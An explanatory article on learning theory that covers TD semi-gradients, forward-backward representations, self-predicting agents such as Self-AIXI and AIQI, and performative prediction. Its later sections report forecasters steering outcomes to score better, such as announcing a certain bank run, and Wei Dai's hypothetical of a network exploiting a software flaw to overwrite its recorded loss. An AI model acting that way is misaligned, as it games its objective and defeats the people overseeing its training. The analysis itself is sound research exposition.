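Semi-gradient updates can make value estimates diverge, but here they prevent collapse, as the case of a single feature f shows. If p is the best multiplier, the average of e × f(S) is zero, since otherwise a different p would reduce the error. The semi-gradient update changes f(S) in proportion to −p × e, so it changes the sum of f² over all states in proportion to the average of e × f(S). That average is zero, so the feature cannot shrink. Following the whole gradient would also change f(S′) in proportion to e. The average of e × f(S′)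 is minus the mean squared error, so the feature would shrink for as long as any error remained.

By the same argument, learning with several features preserves their sizes and the angles between them, so features that start out different cannot become identical. Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated processes, with two features that started at right angles. The features began to line up when the researchers removed the semi-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Practical systems usually meet the predictor condition only roughly, by using a small network that learns faster than the features.

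The theorem allows a single feature to become constant, because a constant can have any size, but the features cannot all become constant. Tang and colleagues also studied what the features learn when P is symmetric, all states are equally common, and the features start at right angles to each other with equal lengths. Learning then moves them towards the leading eigenvectors of P, which are patterns across the states that averaging over next states only rescales. The constant pattern is always one of these, so any useful information must be in the others. M has the same eigenvectors as P, and *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the leading ones as well-established features for learning values.

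When P is not symmetric, this progress can reverse or nearly stop, although the features still improved greatly in most of the random processes. The analysis also assumes linear features, very small steps and a fixed policy, so it does not cover the case in which the features help choose the agent's actions.

### When the representation also defines the policy

Forward-backward representations, introduced by Touati and Ollivier, include that case. They are meant to prepare an agent for any reward before anyone has specified one. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) identify a circular dependency in the method.

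The method uses the successor measure, which extends M to state-action pairs and to continuous spaces. Zheng and colleagues scale it by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution over future state-action pairs. The agent learns two lists of numbers. The forward list F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go after taking action a in state s and then following policy z, and the backward list B describes the destination. Their dot product, F · B, approximates the successor measure divided by how common the destination is in the data.

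When someone specifies a reward, the agent computes z as the average of B times the reward over the data. The product F(s, a, z) · z then adds up the rewards at all future states, weighted by how often the agent will reach them, which is the action value up to a scaling factor. The agent takes the action with the highest product. If F and B were exact, the policy would be optimal, because it would always choose the best action according to its own correct values.

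But F has to predict where policy z leads, and policy z takes whichever action F rates highest. Suppose F rates left slightly above right in the hall for some z. The policy goes left, so the correct prediction for the hall is 0.9 visits to the left room and none to the right room. If a small update reverses the ranking, the policy goes right, and the correct prediction becomes 0.9 visits to the right room and none to the left.

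Q-learning also switches actions when their ranking changes, but the two actions have nearly equal values at that point, so its target hardly moves. The predicted visits, however, can change completely. Zheng and colleagues prove that the update for F and B is not a contraction with factor γ, so the usual proof of convergence fails. They leave open whether the method converges anyway.

To be exact for every reward, the lists must also contain at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. With shorter lists, the error in the best action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

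### Learning about a fixed policy instead

One-step FB, an alternative from Zheng and colleagues, removes the loop. F no longer depends on z and predicts only where the policy that collected the data would go, so its targets don't change when the agent's preferences do. Once someone specifies a reward, the agent picks the action with the highest value, assuming that the data-collecting policy chooses every later action.

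They compared the methods on a task with three states and three actions. After 100,000 training steps, the original method's error in the successor measure ratio had levelled off at about 0.04. The one-step method's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or below within 40,000 steps. Both methods trained on exact successor measures, so bootstrapping cannot explain the original method's failure. But the gap partly reflects their different targets, because the one-step method only had to represent one fixed policy, while the original had to represent the best policy for every reward.

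The one-step method scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of simulated robot tasks. It scored 645 against 246 on the tasks with a four-legged robot, and 378 against 271 on those with a running cheetah. It was slightly behind on the walking tasks, at 379 against 400, and on one of the two maze groups. Several of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 24%, while its results section gives a factor of 1.4.

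The one-step method improves on the old policy only once. In the hall, that is enough to find the reward of 10, because going right is worth 9 whatever the old policy did. But an agent choosing whether to enter the hall would still assume that it would follow the old policy and go left once inside, so it would accept the offer of 2 instead. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fall short when finding the best policy takes several rounds of improvement.

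## Agents that hold a model of their own policy

One-step FB takes the agent's later policy as given. An agent could instead be uncertain about its own policy and keep a self-model, which is a probability distribution over the policies it might be running. It would update this distribution as it observes its own actions.

### AIXI, which plans every step

The theory of self-models builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and assigns higher prior probabilities to those that shorter programs can describe. Each new observation shifts probability towards the environments that predicted it. AIXI predicts the results of its actions using the weighted average of all the environments, written ξ.

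AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected return under ξ. The calculation assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step, so AIXI doesn't need to predict its own behaviour. The environment doesn't have to be Markov and may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. No computer could run AIXI exactly. AIXI is Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a dualistic agent, one that exists outside its environment.

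### Self-AIXI, which predicts its later steps

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of this planning with prediction. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture over environments, ξ, and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. Each policy π has a weight ω(π). When the agent takes action a after history h, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

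ω(π) ← ω(π) × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Here ζ(a | h) is the weighted average of the probabilities that the policies gave to a. Policies that gave a a higher probability than this average gain weight, and those that gave it a lower probability lose weight.

For each possible action a, Self-AIXI calculates the expected return, Q(h, a), of taking a now and drawing every later action from ζ. It then takes the action with the highest Q(h, a).

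This resembles one step of TD learning combined with policy improvement. A greedy TD agent also looks one action ahead and, for everything after that, relies on a value estimate for the policy it has been following. The best single action is at least as good as the average action under ζ, so each choice improves slightly on what the self-model predicted. That choice then enters the history, ζ assigns such choices higher probability, and the next improvement starts from a better policy. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves that their own search will pick. Self-AIXI differs from ordinary TD learning in that it does exact Bayesian inference instead of incrementally adjusting a stored estimate.

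### The self-model trap

Suppose that every day the agent can either take a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5 or enter a room, where it chooses between rewards of 1 and 0. It knows all this, so ξ is correct. Its self-model contains two policies, with weights 0.3 and 0.7. Both take the safe option, but in the room the first would choose 1 and the second would choose 0.

Entering the room is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent takes the safe option. If it did enter, it would choose 1 over 0, so the policy with a weight of 0.3 is the one the agent is running. But both policies predicted the safe option, so taking it leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent makes the same choice every day after that. AIXI would value the room at 1 and enter immediately.

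The can-collecting robot that gave up searching also never tested its low estimate, but it was wrong about the office, while this agent is wrong only about itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a similar agent, an excellent swimmer that wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. It never jumps in because it is not certain that it would swim once in the water.

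An agent can also be right to distrust its own later actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent with a self-model could learn that its plans fail there. If such interference really made the agent in the example choose 0 on 70% of its visits, the correct value for the room would be 0.3, not AIXI's value of 1.

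### The convergence proof and its gap

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI nevertheless comes to perform as well as AIXI. Their proof starts from a standard result about Bayesian learning. If the agent's true policy has positive weight in ζ, the self-model's predictions of what the agent actually does become accurate. Once they are accurate, the best single action is hardly better than what ζ already expected, so the agent can gain almost nothing by changing one action and then following ζ. A lemma then converts this into a bound on the agent's whole shortfall from the best possible return. If the possible gain from one action is below β, then

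shortfall < β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

The first two steps hold in the example, but the third fails. The true policy has positive weight, and the self-model predicts the safe option perfectly. No single change appears to help, because entering appears to be worth only 0.3. The agent still earns 0.5 a day when it could earn 1.

The lemma rules this out with an extra condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". The condition compares how far the agent would fall short of the best return after each action it could take. On average, the largest shortfall must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action it does take, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, 1 + α must be below about 1.11. In the example, counting only the current day's reward, the shortfall is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in the room and 0 after the safe option, so no value of α satisfies the condition.

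Catt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environment. But the environment in the example is ordinary, and the failure comes from the weights in the self-model. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". The swimmer, for instance, would have to know already that it would swim. He tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, that the agent starts out nearly certain it will keep choosing actions in this way. He later marked his proof as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

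Alongside their 2023 proof, Catt and colleagues compared two programs on five simple tasks, with a single run of 10,000 steps on each. Both programs simulated 500 possible futures before every decision. One picked random actions in the later part of each simulation, while the other used a learned self-model. The self-model helped on three tasks, including a small maze where the average reward per step at the end was 1.08, compared with −1.0 without it. It made little difference on the other two. The results suggest that a self-model can make planning more efficient, but since both programs still searched ahead, the experiment did not test an agent that looks only one action ahead.

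### Random exploration closes the gap

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the disputed condition by making Self-AIXI pick a random action with a small probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the agent takes each action at least 5% of the time.

In the example, the agent now enters the room about once every twenty days. Once there, it chooses 1 with probability 0.95. Suppose the two policies in its self-model explore in the same way, so that they choose 1 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. After one visit in which the agent chooses 1, the weight of the correct policy rises from 0.3 to

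0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

Entering is then worth about 0.85, so the agent prefers it from the next day on.

The general proof is similar. With two actions, every sequence of k actions has probability at least (τ/2)ᵏ, so a self-model that was badly wrong about what the agent would do after some sequence would also be slightly wrong about the agent's actual future. Errors about the actual future shrink to zero, so errors about the alternatives must too.

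Kim and Lee then bound the total shortfall. At any moment, it is at most the possible gain from changing one action now, plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, applying this bound L times leaves a sum of one-step gains plus a remainder of at most γᴸ, which can be made as small as desired by increasing L. With probability 1, the agent therefore ends up within some ε of the best possible value and stays there. The shortfall never disappears completely, because the agent never stops taking random actions.

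The guarantee applies only in the limit, and approaching that limit may take a very long time. With τ = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can have a probability of about one in ten trillion.

It also measures the shortfall from wherever the agent has ended up. If the swimmer jumps in at random and then sinks at random, it has no better option left, so its shortfall is zero. An agent that explores forever will eventually take any fatal action that stays within its reach. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard of success for a related reason, citing earlier work in which agents that met stronger standards were certain to die.

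### AIQI, which predicts its returns directly

Kim and Lee also designed AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that models neither its environment nor its policy. It predicts the return that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. AIQI is a Monte Carlo method, so it does not bootstrap. But the rewards it learns from depend on its later actions, so it still has to predict the effects of its own policy.

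AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its return from the history and the proposed action. The return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. Each return is only known H steps later, so the most recent ones are always missing. AIQI therefore inserts a return into the history only once every N steps, with N at least as large as H. It keeps N separate predictors, one for each position in the N-step cycle.

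AIQI also ends up within ε of the best possible value if it explores enough and its scale is fine enough. Earlier agents with comparable guarantees in such general environments all relied on a model of the environment. But the proof requires demanding settings. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it requires at least 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors, and the agent may explore on at most one step in a thousand.

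Kim and Lee compared a simplified version of AIQI with a standard approximation of AIXI. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card version of poker, and finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. Over eight runs per task, AIQI did better on all three for the same computing time. Much of this advantage comes from speed. AIQI does not simulate possible futures, and it ran for 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the AIXI program. On the grid, Kim and Lee also limited the AIXI program to 40 simulations per decision to keep the running time manageable, and they note that it can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The experiments show that AIQI can learn small tasks with little computation, but they did not include Self-AIXI, so they do not show which kind of self-prediction works better.

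AIQI can fall into its own version of the trap if it learns from another policy's behaviour. Kim and Lee give an example in which an agent earns 1 for choosing action 1 at every step of an episode, 0 for starting with action 1 but later switching, and a small reward, say 0.3, for starting with any other action. Suppose the policy that produced the data completes the sequence in only 15% of the episodes it starts with action 1. AIQI then values starting with action 1 at 0.15, which is less than 0.3, so it chooses a different first action when it takes over. AIXI would learn from the same data how the rewards work, then plan the full sequence.

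### The grain of truth problem

The proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI both assume that the agent's model gives positive prior probability to the true process, including the agent's own behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition, called a grain of truth, in 1993 for players who learn to predict each other in repeated games. Even a tiny prior probability is useful, because the bound on a Bayesian learner's total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of one over that probability. The bound for a prior probability of one in a million is twice the bound for one in a thousand.

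Self-AIXI's policy depends on its self-model, so it is hard to ensure that the self-model includes that policy. Suppose the self-model covers a list of policies. The agent computes its choices from the mixture of all of them, and the resulting policy may not be on the list. Adding it changes the mixture, which may change the agent's choices and produce another policy that is not on the list. Listing every computable policy does not help either, because Self-AIXI's own policy need not be computable. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable list exists and left finding one to later work.

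Small examples are easy to construct. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Kalai and Lehrer. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each considers only policies that cooperate up to some fixed round and defect from then on, or defect forever as soon as either player has defected. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same kind. The example covers only one known game and a very narrow range of behaviour.

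### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that makes much larger lists possible. It answers questions of the form "does this program output A with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

An oracle that always gave a definite, correct answer would run into a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output A than B, and then output whichever the oracle's answer implied was less likely. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, which here is one half. It answers yes half the time, so the program outputs A with probability exactly one half, and the random answer is allowed.

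An agent can use such an oracle to estimate its own probability of taking an action without simulating itself. It asks whether the probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow the answer to a range of about 0.001. When a program never produces an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program defines a complete policy.

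Wyeth and colleagues applied this to Self-AIXI, using the list of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. The list includes every ordinary computable policy, and they proved that it also includes a policy for Self-AIXI, as long as the agent may choose at random between equally good actions. The same approach works for several agents that do not know what game they are playing or even that the others exist. If the agents explore suitably, they approach a state in which none could gain much if only it changed its policy.

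This supplies the list that the 2023 proof lacked. Wyeth and colleagues left the off-policy condition open, but an agent that explores no longer needs that condition. Together, the two later papers therefore repair the proof for a version of Self-AIXI that explores and has access to a reflective oracle. Exploration is still necessary. The agent outside the room had a grain of truth of 0.3, which did not help because the agent never saw the evidence that would have raised that figure.

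No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converges to the right answer, but there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even limit-computable, although a version that accepts a small loss of value is. The programs in the experiments use much simpler models that are not guaranteed to include the agent's own policy. Several agents must also all use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. This assumption is more natural for a single agent predicting itself.

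### When the agent is part of the world it predicts

Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but keeps it separate from its model of the world. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its observations change only the weights of environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine the two models in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing both what the agent will do and how everything else will respond. Actions and observations both update a single set of weights over these universes, so the agent's own action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

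Suppose two robots with the same software each choose a door without seeing the other's choice. The left door pays 1 if both choose it and nothing otherwise, while the right door always pays 0.6. One of the robots considers four universes:

| This robot | The other robot | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.45 |
| Left | Right | 0.05 |
| Right | Left | 0.05 |
| Right | Right | 0.45 |

If the robot goes left, only the first two universes remain possible, and the probability that the other robot also goes left is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Going left is therefore worth 0.9, so the robot goes left. If the other robot reasons in the same way, both earn 1. A Self-AIXI agent with separate beliefs would give the other robot a 0.5 chance of going left whichever door it chose itself, so it would value the left door at 0.5 and take the right one. The robot's choice is evidence about the other robot's choice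 because the same software produced both, though one need not cause the other. Similar reasoning can lead an agent to cooperate with its copy in Newcomb-like problems.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are common, since different AI systems may share a base model and separate agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. An agent that gives simpler universes higher prior probability will expect some similarity from the start, because a universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated programs.

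Agents with a joint model may differ from Self-AIXI mainly in what they expect at the start. Wyeth showed informally that when both kinds of agent use reflective oracles, their prior beliefs agree up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can then learn, approximately, that its behaviour and its surroundings are linked, and the joint model can learn that they are not. The difference in initial expectations can still determine a choice that the agent makes only once.

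A joint model also needs a grain of truth. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent that plans with a joint model built from ordinary programs, without a reflective oracle. The agent's own behaviour lies outside its model, and it can fail to learn from some sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by using either reflective oracles or a similar device they devised, a predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can also consult.

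Even then, the model only has to become accurate about what actually happens. If the joint model assigns a 70% probability to the agent choosing 0 in the room, an agent that looks one action ahead will still stay outside. Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that plan a fixed number of actions and use the self-model only for what comes after. An agent that planned two actions ahead would go in, because it would count on choosing 1 and value the room at 1. But the robot at the nuclear site would make the same calculation about a room with high radiation, and would go in expecting to follow its plan.

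## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-model only has to predict the agent that holds it, whereas other predictions reach people who then act on them. If a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic gets heavier. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, readers withdraw their money and make a run more likely.

In the simplest case, the outcome depends on the forecast along a straight line:

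outcome = a + b × forecast

The number b measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. It is negative for the traffic forecast and positive for the bank run. A forecast f is correct if it equals the outcome it causes, so f = a + bf, which gives f = a/(1 − b) unless b is 1.

A forecaster may never find this number. Suppose she uses each outcome as her next forecast. Each step multiplies her error by b, so her forecasts converge only if b is between −1 and 1. With a = 3 and b = −2, the correct forecast is 1. If she starts at 0, the outcomes are 3, −3, 9 and −15, each on the opposite side of 1 from the one before and twice as far away.

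She could instead move only a fraction α of the way towards each outcome. Each update then multiplies her error by 1 − α(1 − b). With b = −2 and α = 0.1, that factor is 0.7, and her forecasts go from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 as they approach 1. For every b below 1, her forecasts converge if α is less than 2/(1 − b), which is 2/3 here.

Small steps do not stop the error from growing when b is above 1. With a = −1 and b = 2, the correct forecast is again 1. But a forecast of 1.1 leads to an outcome of 1.2, so 1.1 appears too low. Replacing the forecast with the outcome doubles the error each time, and steps with α = 0.1 increase it by 10% each time.

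### Learning inside an economy

Economists worked on this problem in the 1980s because prices depend on what people expect them to be. In a model by Margaret Bray, the price is a + b × the expected price, plus random noise, and people expect the average of past prices. The t-th price moves the average by 1/t of the difference between that price and the previous average, so expectations change in small steps.

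Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, analysed a broad class of such models, in which people fit a rule to past data by regression and their use of the rule changes the data. Write β for the rule people believe and T(β) for the rule that actually holds when they believe it. In Bray's model, T(β) = a + bβ. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and the beliefs follow the differential equation

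dβ/dt = T(β) − β

Under further conditions that keep the estimates bounded, beliefs converge to a fixed point of T if the equation is stable there. If the equation is unstable there, beliefs converge to that point with probability 0. In Bray's model, people therefore learn the correct price with probability 1 when b is below 1, and with probability 0 when b is above 1. Marcet and Sargent also noted that the equation can be stable where repeatedly applying T is not, as when b = −2.

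Economists call a fixed point expectationally stable, or E-stable, if it is stable under this equation. Evans and Honkapohja linked E-stability to statistical learning in models where the outcome depends on expectations for several future periods.

The people in these models are not ideal reasoners, because they assume that prices follow a fixed rule even though their own learning keeps changing it. They can also learn very slowly. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, time in the equation is the sum of the step sizes so far, which after t observations is only about the logarithm of t. An initial error in Bray's model therefore shrinks roughly as 1/t to the power 1 − b. At b = 0.6, the value in the lecture's example, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 300 times as many observations, compared with ten times as many without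 feedback.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine-learning systems often face the same feedback. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank will charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that appeared while the last one was in use. Retraining is the replacement method applied to a whole model instead of a single number.

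Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ms/c is below 1. Here s is how far the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters, m is how much the slope of the loss can change per unit shift in the data, and c is the smallest curvature of the loss, which must be above zero. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most sd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most msd. Because the loss has curvature of at least c, this change in slope moves its minimum by at most msd/c. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between models by at most ms/c. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so it converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

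For a forecast of one number with squared error, m and c are both 2 and s is the absolute value of b, so the condition is again that b lies between −1 and 1. The theorem's condition does not depend on the direction in which the data move. This is why the separate theorem by Perdomo and colleagues for small gradient steps also requires a weak response and does not cover b = −2, even though small steps succeed there.

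A simulation of loan applicants used real credit records and an assumed rule for how people adjust details, such as their number of credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot.

Some problems have no stable forecast. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. This example depends on the sudden jump in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when the forecast is 0, or above it when the forecast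 is 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

### The best score can go to a false forecast

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, if those data are held fixed. Another model may still have a lower loss on its own data, because those data are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 1/2. The stable forecast is 0.75, since it makes the chance 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 raises the chance to only 0.767, so it is wrong by almost seven percentage points. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because a coin that lands heads more often is easier to predict.

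Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing the loss by learning, which fits the present data better, and by steering, which moves the data somewhere more predictable. Going from 0.75 to 0.833 increases the loss on the present data by 0.0069, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0111.

Strictly proper scoring rules do not always remove the temptation. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper rule guarantees this when the forecast can influence the outcome. For any such rule, there are cases with a single self-fulfilling forecast where some other forecast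 scores better, even when the world responds only weakly to the forecast.

These cases are typical. Near a self-fulfilling forecast, a small misreport lowers the score almost not at all through inaccuracy, because the score peaks there with zero slope. But the misreport also shifts the outcome, which changes the score in proportion to the size of the shift, so a small misreport in the right direction nearly always raises the score. The exceptions are points where the forecast has no influence or where a small shift in the outcome doesn't affect the score, as at 1/2 under squared error.

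The bank run example in the same paper shows how bad the incentive can be. If the newspaper forecasts a run with probability p, the actual probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error ranks the options as follows:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
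| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the probability of a run, and no other forecast would make a run more likely.

For forecasts with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probabilities as one likes, provided that a limit is known on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. Under these rules the stakes must vary enormously, so that an error near 2/3 might cost millions of dollars and the same error near 1/2 a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Under a quadratic score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast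 and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy cases, and real forecasts may have much more or much less influence.

### Training that leaves out the forecast's influence

A forecaster can also learn without maximising the score in this sense. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) considers training that treats the outcome probabilities as constant while adjusting the forecast, much as the semi-gradient TD update treats its target as constant. Such training can settle only on a self-fulfilling forecast, because at any other forecast, moving towards the outcome probabilities would still improve a strictly proper score with those probabilities held fixed.

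Ordinary training does this without any special design. After each forecast, the update moves the forecast towards the outcome that occurred, without considering what would have happened after a different forecast. With squared error, this is the small-step method from the start of the section. In the bank example, if the newspaper starts at 0.5, runs occur with probability 0.476, so its forecast drifts down and settles at 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, runs occur with probability 0.718, and the forecast drifts up to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is also self-fulfilling, but the outcome responds too strongly to the forecast there, as it does when b is above 1, so any small error grows.

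Other training methods bring the influence back in. If a system tries out forecasts at random and reinforces whichever ones scored well, as policy-gradient methods do, it will learn to announce that a run is certain. Learning a Q-value for each possible forecast has the same effect. Treutlein and Hudson add a less obvious route, in which engineers try many versions of a training algorithm and keep the one with the best total score over a long period. That search favours algorithms that steer, even if each of them ignores its influence at every single update. (Researchers have built tests for hidden incentives of this kind.)

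A self-fulfilling forecast can be accurate and still do harm. If the newspaper publishes 0.9, its forecast is perfectly accurate and the bank will probably fail. The newspaper can never learn from its records that 0.1 would have been just as accurate and that the bank would probably have survived. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. Which of the two forecasts the newspaper ends up with depends only on where it started. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer such a forecaster to one that chooses among outcomes to improve its score, but they consider it safest to ask only for predictions that cannot affect what they predict.

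### Why learners usually fit their beliefs to the world

Prediction error falls when a system's beliefs change to better match the world, or when the world changes to better match its beliefs. In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) asked why learning systems mostly reduce error by changing their beliefs. He suggested, as a rough intuition, that the reason lies in how training assigns credit.

Suppose a neural network can answer Monday's question slightly badly in a way that makes Tuesday's question much easier. On Monday, training weakens the parts of the network that produced the bad answer. On Tuesday, it strengthens whichever parts produced the good answer, whether or not they contributed to Monday's. The parts that produced the manipulation receive the whole penalty but share the reward with parts that weren't penalized, so they tend to lose influence over time. The manipulation could survive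 if the same parts produced both answers, but Demski thought this would be fragile.

He made the same argument about Bayesian learners. Suppose a manipulating hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1. Each Monday, the manipulating hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.4 and the rival gives it 0.5. The manipulation makes Tuesday's outcome easy to predict, but both hypotheses give it a probability of 0.9, so only Monday's forecasts change their relative weights. The odds in favour of the manipulating hypothesis fall by a fifth each week, and after ten weeks its weight is down to 0.49. Eventually it will have too little weight to sway the combined forecast, and the manipulation will stop. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can learn to accept a loss now for a gain later, because it credits Monday's action with Tuesday's reward.

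Demski calls it partial agency when a system optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that ignoring later questions is not enough to make a system fit its beliefs to the world. Training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, such as a low number in the memory that stores its loss. The network will answer well as long as that is the only way to lower the number. A more capable version might produce an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the number, or the correct answer stored beside it. This would lower the recorded loss on the present question, so Demski's argument about credit does not rule it out.

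Another commenter thought such a goal was unlikely because it requires a detailed model of the computer, and training would probably produce a simpler goal first. Dai replied that simpler goals would do worse on varied questions, so enough further training might favour the dangerous one. Demski agreed that the two ideas are not equivalent and that ignoring the future may be the weaker condition. Demski's argument still describes what training rewards as long as nothing interferes with the training, but the system in Dai's example has become able to interfere.

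### When rewards depend on the policy itself

A policy can influence its own rewards, just as a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it chose, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably earns more reward. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they cut the cars off, and careful driving becomes less rewarding.

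The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts what the agent will do and fills a box accordingly. In the version Bell and colleagues use, an open box contains 5 and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent takes either the closed box alone or both boxes. If its policy takes only the closed box with probability q, that box contains 10 with probability q. Taking only the closed box is worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 10q + 5.

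Taking both boxes is better by 5 whatever q is, so an agent that learns action values will take both more and more often. As it does so, q falls to 0 and its reward falls to 5, below the 10 it would have earned by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues proved that this is a general limit. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is among the best available, given the rewards that the policy itself brings about. Suppose an agent's value estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and it increasingly takes the actions it rates highest. If its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting, because otherwise the agent would come to rate another action higher and switch to it. Always taking one box is the best policy, but it is not ratifiable, so such an agent can't converge to it. A self-fulfilling forecast meets a similar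 condition, since it is the best forecast given the probabilities it brings about.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the agent may never reach it. Another example is based on a story in which Death predicts which city a traveller will go to and waits there. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability q, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5q and Damascus is worth 10q. The two are equal when q = 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 6.67.

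An ε-greedy agent whose exploration rate decays to zero cannot settle there, because it nearly always goes to whichever city it rates higher. When it rates Aleppo higher, Aleppo is worth about 5 and Damascus about 10. Once its estimates reflect this, it switches to Damascus, which is then worth about 0, while Aleppo is worth about 10. It overshoots every time, like the forecaster who replaced her whole forecast when b was −2.

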